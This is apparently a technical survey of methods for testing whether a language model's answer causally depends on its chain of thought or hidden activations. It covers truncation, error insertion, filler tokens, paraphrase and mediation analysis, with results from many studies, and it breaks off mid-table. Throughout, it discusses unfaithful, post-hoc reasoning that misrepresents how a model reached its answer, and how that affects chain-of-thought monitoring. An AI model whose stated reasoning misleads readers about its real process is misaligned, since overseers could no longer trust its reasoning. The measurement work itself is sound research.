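# Measuring Whether a Language Model's Answer Causally Depends on Its Intermediate Steps

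## What it means for an answer to depend on an intermediate step

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the tokens before it. Between a question and its answer, the model may write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, fill in a checklist, or trace the run of a computer program line by line. Every prediction also passes through hidden activations, which are layers of numbers inside the network that users never see. Even when one of these steps appears to lead to the answer, it takes an experiment to find out whether the answer depends on it or would have been the same without it.

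People already act as if a model's answers depend on its intermediate steps. Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of trouble, which helps only if the reasoning is related to what the model does next. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who adjusts one entry in a grading form that a model has filled in and expects the grade to change accordingly. If the model based the grade directly on the student's answer, correcting the form will not change the grade.

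### A rubric with four items

Suppose a model grades a student's chemistry answer against a rubric of four true/false items, worth 2, 2, 3 and 3 points. It marks them true, true, false, true, and then gives a grade of 7. Call everything the model receives (the instructions, the rubric, the student's answer) the input, X. The completed form is the mediator, M, and the grade is the answer, Y. A fixed rule, the decision function C, turns any completed form into the grade it implies. Here it adds up the points, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

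$$C(m) = 2m_1 + 2m_2 + 3m_3 + 3m_4, \qquad C(1,1,0,1) = 7.$$

The grade agrees with the form, but the model could have produced it in two ways. It may have filled in the form and added up the points, in which case the influence runs X → M → Y. Or it may have settled on 7 points before filling in the form, then made both the form and the grade match that score. In that case the influence runs along a second arrow, directly from X to Y, that bypasses the form.

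When the model writes the grade, it has both the form and the student's answer in its context, so the architecture allows a causal arrow from each to the grade. According to *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the default causal graph of a language model contains every arrow that points forward in the text, but a given model on a given task may use only some of them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's reasoning does not necessarily cause its answer just because the model produces the reasoning first.

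Suppose we now flip the third item to true, leave everything else unchanged, and ask for the grade again. The form now implies 10, so a model that relies on it answers 10, while a model that bypasses it still answers 7. The two were indistinguishable before the flip. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) draws the same contrast with two imaginary rules, one that recomputes the answer from the edited step and one that copies an unchanged cue. Both rules solve the original task, but only the first solves the edited one.

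An answer causally relies on a mediator if changing the mediator while keeping the input fixed would change the answer in the way the mediator implies. This reliance comes in degrees. A model may follow the edited form and answer 10 for some students, answer 7 for others despite the edit, and occasionally answer 9 because it made a mistake adding up the form. Causal reliance also doesn't measure good judgement. Flipping the third item on the form did not improve the student's answer, so 7 may well be the fairer grade.

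### Observing a mediator and setting it

The difference between watching a form and changing it has a standard mathematical statement. Write the two steps as equations, where the ε terms stand for the randomness in how a model picks its tokens:

$$M = f_M(X, \varepsilon_M), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, M, \varepsilon_Y).$$

In a complete bypass, M appears in the second equation but doesn't affect its value. In a thousand graded answers, an observer would see forms that imply 7 next to grades of 7 and forms that imply 4 next to grades of 4. Both kinds of model produce this pattern, because X drives both the form and the grade. An intervention distinguishes the two. In the account that Pearl (1995) made standard in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, intervening on a variable means replacing the equation that normally produces it with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. For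 the rubric, that means replacing $f_M$ with the flipped form m′ and observing Y. The usual notation is do(M = m′), and the quantity of interest is $P(Y \mid X = x, do(M = m'))$.

Bao and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written working and whether it depends directly on the input. On sums of long numbers, GPT-3.5 was right 78.2% of the time with its own working. Accuracy was 76.4% when the experimenters replaced digits in the working at random, a difference too small to count as an effect. It fell to 22.8% when they left the working alone and added a remark to the instruction that suggested a wrong sum. The input therefore affected the answer directly, and the working hardly affected it. Consistent with this, more than 60% of the model's faulty workings for addition still ended in the right sum. The pattern was reversed on grade-school word problems, where random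 digits in the working cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and the misleading remark made no difference. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model relies on its reasoning without specifying the task.

The same group sorted 24 model-task pairs by which arrows they detected in each. Ten pairs showed both arrows, and only four showed the pure chain from instruction through reasoning to answer. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to reasoning models, which think at length before they write their explanation. DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, showed the pure chain on five of six tasks.

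The label "chain" overstates what the experiments show. In both studies it means that rewording the instruction or adding a misleading remark had no significant effect while the reasoning stayed fixed. Neither study changed the question, so the answer could still depend directly on it. The label also covers very different strengths of dependence. When its written steps were randomised, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 99.0% to 65.2% on multiplication but only from 80.7% to 74.0% on a set of logic questions, and both count as chains. The model could still use the question and its earlier thinking, which were evidently often enough for it to answer correctly.

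### Why no identification theorem is needed

Some papers support this kind of measurement with a result from causal inference called the front-door criterion. It doesn't fit.

Pearl devised the criterion for people who cannot run the experiment. In his example, X is smoking, Y is lung cancer, and an unobserved gene may cause both the cancer and the craving for nicotine. Researchers can't assign people to smoke, but they can measure the tar in people's lungs, M. If M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, and no hidden common cause spoils the link from X to M or the link from M to Y, then purely observational data yield the effect of smoking on cancer:

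$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\, P(x').$$

The first front-door condition requires that all of X's effect on Y pass through M, with no direct arrow from X to Y. This is a problem in the study of language models, because whether that direct arrow exists is what researchers want to test. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, defines faithful reasoning as the case in which the instruction influences the answer only through the written chain. Assuming the front-door condition therefore means assuming that the model is faithful in that sense, which leaves nothing to test.

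The formula can be badly wrong when the assumption is false. Suppose a model bypasses M completely, so its answer depends only on the input. Then $P(y \mid x', m)$ equals $P(y \mid x')$, the inner sum reduces to $P(y)$, and x drops out of the result. The formula therefore incorrectly gives the input no effect on the answer.

*Causal Prompting* (2024) and *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) both treat the chain of thought as a front-door mediator to correct for biases a model picked up in training. Both assume, as a modelling choice, that no arrow runs directly from X to Y. *Causal Prompting* explicitly simplifies the graph to meet the front-door criterion. Somov and colleagues also cite the front-door structure, but their model predicts Y from both X and M, which the criterion forbids. This doesn't affect their experiments, because they edit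 M while holding X fixed and observe Y, a procedure that is sound whether or not X directly affects Y.

Replacing an intermediate step is a sound way to test whether the answer depends on it because the experimenter controls the system. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests a model that makes navigation decisions from images. The experimenters replace the model's thinking block with a fixed passage about a right-turn exit. They keep the images, instructions and model parameters the same, so no hidden common cause can account for a change in the decision. When the intermediate step m′ is text, the model's answer probabilities given the input x and m′ are the same whether the model wrote m′ or someone pasted it in, because the model reads the same tokens either way. Anyone who can paste text into that position can compute these probabilities, but most companies with closed models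 don't let outsiders rewrite the reasoning.

The intervention measures only the effect of that particular replacement, including anything odd about it. A form that visibly contradicts the student's answer, for example, may affect a model in ways unrelated to the form's points.

### What can stand in the middle

Written reasoning is the least precisely defined kind of mediator. Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it and replaced it with a row of dots. Free prose usually lacks a rule like C, so if someone corrupts the third sentence of an argument about light and sound waves, it may be obvious that something should change but unclear what the new answer should be.

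Structured forms lack that freedom but allow a definite prediction. They include checklists, queries over a table, and traces that list a program's variables at each line. The experimenter flips an entry or changes a value, and C determines the answer that must follow. Somov and colleagues report a real case similar to the rubric above, but with eight items worth one point each. The model Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. After the experimenters flipped one of them to false, it gave a 6, as a model that relies on the checklist should.

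Editing hidden activations gives researchers the finest control, but these edits are the hardest to interpret. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the options: the output of a whole layer, a single neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. To set one of these, researchers overwrite it with its value from another input, with an average over many inputs, or with zero. Neurons don't come labeled with what they represent, so researchers must first show that the activation carries the content in question, such as "the third item is true". *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) requires several kinds of evidence before it accepts a hidden state as a mediator. The state must predict the outcome before the visible text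 has settled it. Removing the state must reduce performance more than removing a matched control does, and transplanting a correct version into a failing run must fix more answers than a random transplant does.

These kinds of mediator overlap. A model reads its own completed form through the activations at the form's tokens, and it computed those activations with the student's answer already in its context. *CASE* notes this for chains of thought in general. An influence can therefore pass through those activations without passing through the form's content.

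### Reliance, faithfulness, plausibility and self-consistency

Much of the literature reports its findings in terms of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a tidy rubric with sensible marks is plausible even if the grade didn't come from it. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation. They also argue that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was accurate would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

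Causal reliance is narrower than faithfulness. A chain of thought reads as the working that leads to the answer, so if the answer doesn't depend on it, it misdescribes the process in at least that respect. But an answer can also depend on a chain of thought that is unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues consider the possibility that a model encodes useful information in its punctuation or choice of words. Its answer would then depend heavily on the text, but the text would still mislead a human reader about why the model gave that answer. They also allow that reasoning written after the conclusion was settled might describe the real process correctly, so a lack of reliance doesn't prove that every sentence in the explanation is false. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree also applies to reliance.

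Self-consistency is agreement between a model's mediator and its answer when nobody has intervened, as when the form implies a grade of 7 and the model gives a 7. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, call it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They use the term more broadly, to include tests that edit a model's text, on the ground that these tests compare outputs and don't examine the model's internals. That seems too strict for the present question, because an edit with the input held fixed does establish that the answer depends on the text, even if it doesn't show how. The claim that self-consistency is necessary also needs qualifying in the narrow sense, since a model that reads its own form faithfully but adds 2, 2 and 3 to get 8 has relied on the form despite being inconsistent.

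### Five ways to measure reliance

Researchers set M and watch Y in five main ways. The oldest is to damage the written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, and count how often the answer changes. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the problem and the reasoning separately, and compares the direct effect on the answer with the indirect effect that passes through the reasoning. Known-target edits, such as the flip from 7 to 10, test whether the answer changes to the one value that the edited step implies. Other researchers intervene on the network's weights or activations. For example, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) overwrites the activations at the tokens where a model states a step with those from a run in which the step came out differently. Resampling replaces a step with alternatives that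 the model might have written at that point, and compares the resulting answers.

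## Damaging the written reasoning and watching the answer

If an answer depends on the reasoning written before it, cutting or corrupting that reasoning should change the answer. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't need the text. These tests remain popular because they are easy to run. An experimenter can count how often the answer changes without a decision function for free prose. The tests also don't require access to the model's weights or activations, only a way to give it altered reasoning and ask for an answer.

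### The four tests

Lanham and colleagues set out four tests in 2023, and researchers still run variations of them. In one of the 2023 questions, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model has to work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 and picks the option 7.2%.

Early answering cuts the reasoning short. The experimenters split the chain of thought into sentences and ask for an answer after none of them, after the first, after the first two, and so on. If the model already picks 7.2% with no reasoning, the multiplication it then wrote made no difference. The test is meant to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is settled.

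Adding mistakes is another way to test for the same failure. A second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error. The experimenters delete everything after that sentence, because the later sentences would reveal the original conclusion. The model under test then writes the rest again. In the TV example, the 24% became 20%. The model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

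The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots. A model does some computation at every token it reads, so a long chain might help only by allowing more computation, with the words contributing nothing. If so, dots should raise accuracy too.

Paraphrasing tests whether the model encodes useful information in its punctuation or word choice. Another model, which never sees the question, rewords the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the model under test continues from there. If the model relies on such information, rewording should destroy it and accuracy should fall. The experimenters reword only the opening because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a paraphrase would preserve it.

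For early answering and adding mistakes, Lanham and colleagues condense the results into a score called the area over the curve. Take all chains with n sentences. Let $s_n(u)$ be the share of answers that match the original answer when the model sees only a fraction u of the chain. The score is the area between this curve and a perfect match, averaged over chain lengths, where $w_n$ is the share of chains that have n sentences:

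$$\text{AOC}_n = 1 - \int_0^1 s_n(u)\,du, \qquad \text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n\,\text{AOC}_n.$$

Suppose a model's answers after zero, one, two, three and four sentences of a four-sentence chain match its final answer 40%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the time. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is 0.675 and the area over it is 0.325. The area over the curve is the score, and a score of 0 means the reasoning never changed an answer. In the mistakes test, u is the fraction of the chain that comes before the error.

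### What the 2023 experiments found

The model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained on human feedback. It answered questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with 100 sampled chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

| Benchmark | Early answering (AOC) | Adding mistakes (AOC) | Accuracy without reasoning | Change in accuracy with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
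| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | +2.3 |
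| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | +0.8 |

The two tests rank the benchmarks in almost the same order. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the bottom three benchmarks.

Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the scores had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. This holds for seven of the eight benchmarks. Across all eight, the early-answering scores and the accuracy changes in the table correlate at about 0.7, but this is almost entirely because of AQuA, and without it the correlation is about −0.1. LogiQA shows that a model can rely on reasoning that barely improves its accuracy. Reasoning changed many of the model's answers there but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

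Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in two models that answer questions about sound. Their answers barely changed after a paraphrase but changed much more after truncation, added errors or dummy text.

Filler dots gave the 2023 model no gain in accuracy, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Some recent models do benefit from dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to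 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, which were among the benchmarks in the 2023 study. The gains vary considerably between models, so the filler test has to be run separately on each one.

### Finer scores

Damage can make a model much less sure of its answer without changing the answer, and a count of changed answers misses this. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, therefore compare the probability of the original answer before the damage, z, with its probability afterwards, z′:

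$$\Delta p = z - z', \qquad \Delta \log p = \log z - \log z'.$$

They prefer the logarithmic version because the plain difference can never exceed z, so a model that started out unsure would seem to rely less on its reasoning.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a score meant for comparing models, normalized logit difference decay. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The experimenters corrupt one step, delete the steps after it, and measure how far the correct answer's logit leads the best wrong one:

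$$LD = \frac{\ell(\text{correct}) - \ell(\text{best wrong})}{S}, \qquad \text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If the lead falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. A score above 100 means a wrong answer has overtaken the right one, and a negative score means the damage made the model more confident in the right answer. Only the division by the clean lead makes scores comparable across models. Ye and colleagues also include S, the typical spread of the model's logits, to put different architectures on one scale, but S is the same for the clean and corrupted chains, so it cancels.

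The experiments covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 100 examples per task. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 96.7 for Llama, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5 for Gemma. On a logic task with invented words, the models were almost always right, yet their scores were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, in the same order. These figures come from the paper's tables; its running text swaps Llama and DeepSeek. Damaging Gemma's reasoning increased its lead on the logic task, which a count of changed answers would have shown as no change.

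The scores usually peaked when the corrupted step was 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, and Ye and colleagues infer that the steps after that contribute little. Their design doesn't fully support this inference because they also delete the later steps. As they acknowledge, a low score may mean that the model ignored the corrupted step or that the steps before it were already enough. A high score may result from the deletion, since a model that has to answer a mathematics question halfway through its working may fail whatever the corrupted step contains.

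Counting and logits both work best with short, fixed answers. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) adapts the mistakes test to open-ended answers. The experiment reverses the logic of the first reasoning step, has a GPT-4o agent continue from there, and has Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how similar the new answer a* is to the original answer a. The score is $\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$, where S here is the similarity rating, between 0 and 1. Khanzadeh counts a violation if the answers are nearly the same despite a strong enough contradiction in the reasoning.

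Violation rates were 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one case the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing global warming, and its answer was still almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97). The figures are rough because the overall rate of 77% is based on 30 traces, although the paper describes a set of 500 queries.

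The interpretation is also harsher than the evidence supports. Khanzadeh observes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position. An agent that writes down a correction and then follows it may be relying heavily on its written reasoning, even though it rejects the sentence the experimenter planted.

### The score follows ability and difficulty

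The main objection is that these scores largely reflect how well the model can do the task. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Two correct answers to the same question must agree, so reasoning can change the answer on at most $(1-a_0)+(1-a_1)$ of the questions, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies without and with reasoning. That ceiling is 8% for ARC Easy, where both accuracies were 96%, and 100% for AQuA, so ARC Easy could not have scored anywhere near AQuA, however the model used its reasoning.

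This matters most for a shortcut that Lanham and colleagues used to compare model sizes. They measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, because this rate was a good predictor of the results of the early-answering and added-mistakes tests. On seven of eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one, and they concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully.

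Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three open model families. Their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without reasoning about 99% of the time. By this measure it ignored its reasoning almost completely. In fact it could not do the tasks at all and kept choosing the same letter. To correct for this, they divided the rate of matching answers by N, the rate at which a model picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options:

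$$\text{Unfaithfulness}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\text{same answer with and without reasoning})}{N}.$$

With four options, a model that always picks A gets 1/1 = 1 and a model that guesses at random gets 0.25/0.25 = 1, so the correction gives both incapable models the same low score. A model that is always right gets 1/0.25 = 4, because the correct option keeps its letter in only a quarter of shuffles. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation (R²) in the raw measure and 74% in the corrected one. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate of changed answers is a poor measure of faithfulness, because it would count every model that solves a task well as unfaithful by definition.

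They tested the shortcut and not the area over the curve, but early answering with no sentences kept is the same measurement as the shortcut, so their objection applies in part to the area as well. The objection is strongest when the score is used to measure faithfulness. If the score is used only to measure whether a model relies on its reasoning, a link with ability may be real, because a model that knows the answer has less need to work it out. The score still can't show whether such a model ignored its reasoning or used it and reached the same answer it would have given anyway.

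Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the link with difficulty directly. They took 7,691 chains of thought that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers and damaged one step of each, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They used seven kinds of damage, from a changed number to a confident assertion of a wrong answer. The model then continued from the damaged step. Jia and Mu sorted the 21,238 continuations into those that silently ignored the damage, those that openly corrected it and those that ended in a wrong answer. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer was 3.9% on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

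The mathematics problems had received only numerical damage, so the type of damage might have explained the gap. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations:

| Share of wrong answers after damage | Grade-school mathematics | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a regression over all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of damage for 0.8%. The type can matter more than the 0.8% suggests. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers misled Gemma more than three times as often as misleading text did. Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for difficulty, because the question format and the kinds of damage were the same throughout. The rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

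Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order across the three benchmarks, with rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning had rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, which followed neither that order nor the model's accuracy.

Two features of the study probably exaggerate the gradient. It kept only chains that led to correct answers, which removed more of the hard questions, and the hard questions that remained may be ones the model barely got right. Human annotators also found that automatic scoring had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, they put the rate of wrong answers on that benchmark at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The ranking of the benchmarks stayed the same, with 15% wrong on MMLU and none on grade-school mathematics.

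Much larger models show a similar contrast. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran early answering on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, both models could give their final answer with high accuracy almost as soon as they began to reason. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as they reasoned.

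Difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model, which Resck and colleagues isolated by giving four small models the same questions in eight languages. The content stayed fixed while the models' knowledge varied. On questions of knowledge, a one-word mistake in the reasoning shifted the probability of the answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba ones. On mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer in any language, the average effect was about the same across languages. They suggest that models rely on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer.

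They also checked whether their result merely reflected differences in accuracy, as Bentham and colleagues' criticism would suggest. When they kept only correct answers, the trend on knowledge questions halved and lost statistical significance, though the contrast with mathematics and logic remained. The models produced usable reasoning and answers for only 35% of the Yoruba questions. Their explanation is plausible, but these data don't fully separate it from the effect of accuracy.

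A low score on an easy benchmark is weak evidence about how the same model behaves on hard problems. A difference between two models' scores means little unless the models are about equally good at the task.

### Sensitivity to damage without use of the content

Even if ability and difficulty are held constant, a changed answer shows that the damage had an effect, but not that the model used the content of the damaged step. The damage may have made the text strange enough to worsen the model's performance, especially if the model would never have written such text itself. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two benchmarks.

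The clearest evidence comes from paraphrases, which are supposed to keep the meaning. A model that relies on the content of its reasoning should therefore keep its answer. In experiments by Resck and colleagues, paraphrasing changed the answer twice as often as replacing one word with its opposite. They concluded that their paraphrases had substantially altered the reasoning, and sensibly reclassified them as a form of corruption. But they could tell only by checking the edits, because the score doesn't distinguish a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning from a mistake inserted on purpose.

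The amount of damage also matters. When Bao and colleagues put random digits throughout the working, GPT-3.5 was almost unable to solve grade-school word problems. When Jia and Mu changed a single number or operation and let Gemma write the rest, only 3.9% of answers went wrong. The two experiments used different models, but they also measured different things.

An unchanged answer is just as ambiguous. Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so in up to 20% of cases the model may have had no real error to follow. A model may also notice a real error, correct it in writing and rely on the correction.

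If all the tests measured the same quantity, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models and two benchmarks in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Training on one of the four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. The improvement carried over more often than not, but far less consistently than it would if the tests were interchangeable.

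Lanham and colleagues anticipated much of this. They describe their approach as "defense-in-depth", in which each test is meant to rule out one way that reasoning can be unfaithful, not to prove that it is faithful. They also concede that they can't tell how much weight each test deserves, or whether their list of failures is complete, without an independent record of how the model reached its answer.

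The reply is fair, and it limits what anyone can claim from a high score. If damaging the text changes the answer, that is evidence that the text made some difference. Evidence that the model used a particular step requires an edit that implies one specific new answer. The altered TV problem came close, since 24% was changed to 20% and the model then worked out 6%. But 6% wasn't one of the options, and the score recorded only that the model's choice had changed from 7.2% to 4.67%.

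## Measuring how much of an effect passes through the reasoning

Counting changed answers shows whether the reasoning affected each answer. Mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and the social sciences, is meant to measure how large that effect was. The experimenter changes the input, measures how far the answer moves, and calculates what share of that change passed through the reasoning. The share is high if the model relies heavily on its reasoning and close to zero if the model bypasses it.

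### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the standard definitions. In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The aspirin may also affect the disease, so the drug can act on the disease both directly and through the aspirin. To find the direct effect, a doctor would give patients the drug but keep each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, the doctor would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug.

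In studies of language models, a hint in the prompt often plays the part of the drug, for example a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The reasoning plays the part of the aspirin. Let x be the question alone and x′ the question with the hint, and let $M_x$ and $M_{x'}$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after input x and reasoning m. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are then

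$$\text{TE} = E[Y(x', M_{x'}) - Y(x, M_x)],$$
$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(x', M_x) - Y(x, M_x)],$$
$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(x, M_{x'}) - Y(x, M_x)].$$

"Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it would have had under one of the two inputs. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at one chosen value in every case. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding a variable constant can't block the direct path.

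Doctors can't run this experiment on people, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a language model it only takes the ability to paste the reasoning from one run into another. Suppose an experimenter does so and finds these probabilities for the hinted answer:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.10 | 0.40 |
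| Question with the hint | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The hint alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. The hinted reasoning alone raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. Together they raise it to 0.80, a total effect of 0.70. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.45, and the remaining 0.25 is interaction, which appears only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present. For instance, a one-sided argument for D might influence the model more when the professor's opinion is also in the prompt.

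### Why there is no single percentage

In the example, there are two good answers for the percentage of the effect that went through the reasoning, depending on whether the interaction is counted. Without the interaction, it is the indirect effect, 0.30 out of 0.70, or 43%. With the interaction, it is everything except the direct effect. The direct effect is 0.15 out of 0.70, or 21%, which leaves 79% for the reasoning.

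Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives each figure a meaning. The 43% is the part of the effect that mediation explains, or what the hinted reasoning achieves in a prompt without the hint. The 79% is the part owed to mediation, or what would disappear if the reasoning couldn't respond to the hint. The total always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which here means taking the hint away:

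$$\text{TE} = \text{NDE} - \text{NIE}_{\text{reverse}} = 0.15 - (0.25 - 0.80) = 0.70.$$

In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total and the two percentages agree. Language models are not linear, so the percentages can differ widely. In Pearl's worked example, a training programme raises students' exam success by 46 percentage points, partly because they do more homework. About 30% of the gain would disappear without the extra homework, but the extra homework alone would produce less than 8% of it, because homework does little for students outside the programme.

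In extreme cases, relying on one number can be badly misleading. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the patient recovers. Similarly, if a model followed its hinted reasoning only when the hint was present, the indirect effect would be zero even though the answer depended completely on the reasoning. Publishing all four probabilities avoids this problem.

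Averaging over many questions can also hide reliance. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, coded 1 and 0, and swapping its reasoning reverses every answer. If half the answers go from yes to no and half from no to yes, the average change is zero even though every answer depended on the reasoning. Averaging the size of each change, whatever its direction, recovers the dependence:

$$E[Y' - Y] = 0, \qquad E|Y' - Y| = P(Y' \neq Y) = 1.$$

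When a model samples its answers, two identical runs sometimes disagree, so the unsigned score is above zero even for reasoning that has no effect. The experimenter therefore has to compare the score with the disagreement between identical runs. Effects on the probability of a hinted answer are less likely to cancel out, because the hint pushes the model toward a known answer.

### The first measurements

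*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was an early application of these definitions to single components of a language model. Given the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 continued with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the text and setting one neuron or attention head to the value it had taken for "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" and holding the component at its value for "nurse".

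Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. This is less surprising for a single neuron, because if it transmits almost none of the effect, the indirect effect is near zero and the direct effect is near the total. A whole chain of thought can transmit most of an effect, so interaction between the direct and indirect paths could make the sum differ much more from the total.

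Paul and colleagues took the chain of thought as the mediator in 2024 and tested twelve models, all now several generations old. GPT-4 wrote a changed version of each problem, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. One question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the changed version replaced Vulcan with Neptune, who like Poseidon is a god of the sea. For the indirect effect, the model saw the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning. For the direct effect, it saw the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning. The score was the resulting fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

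| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
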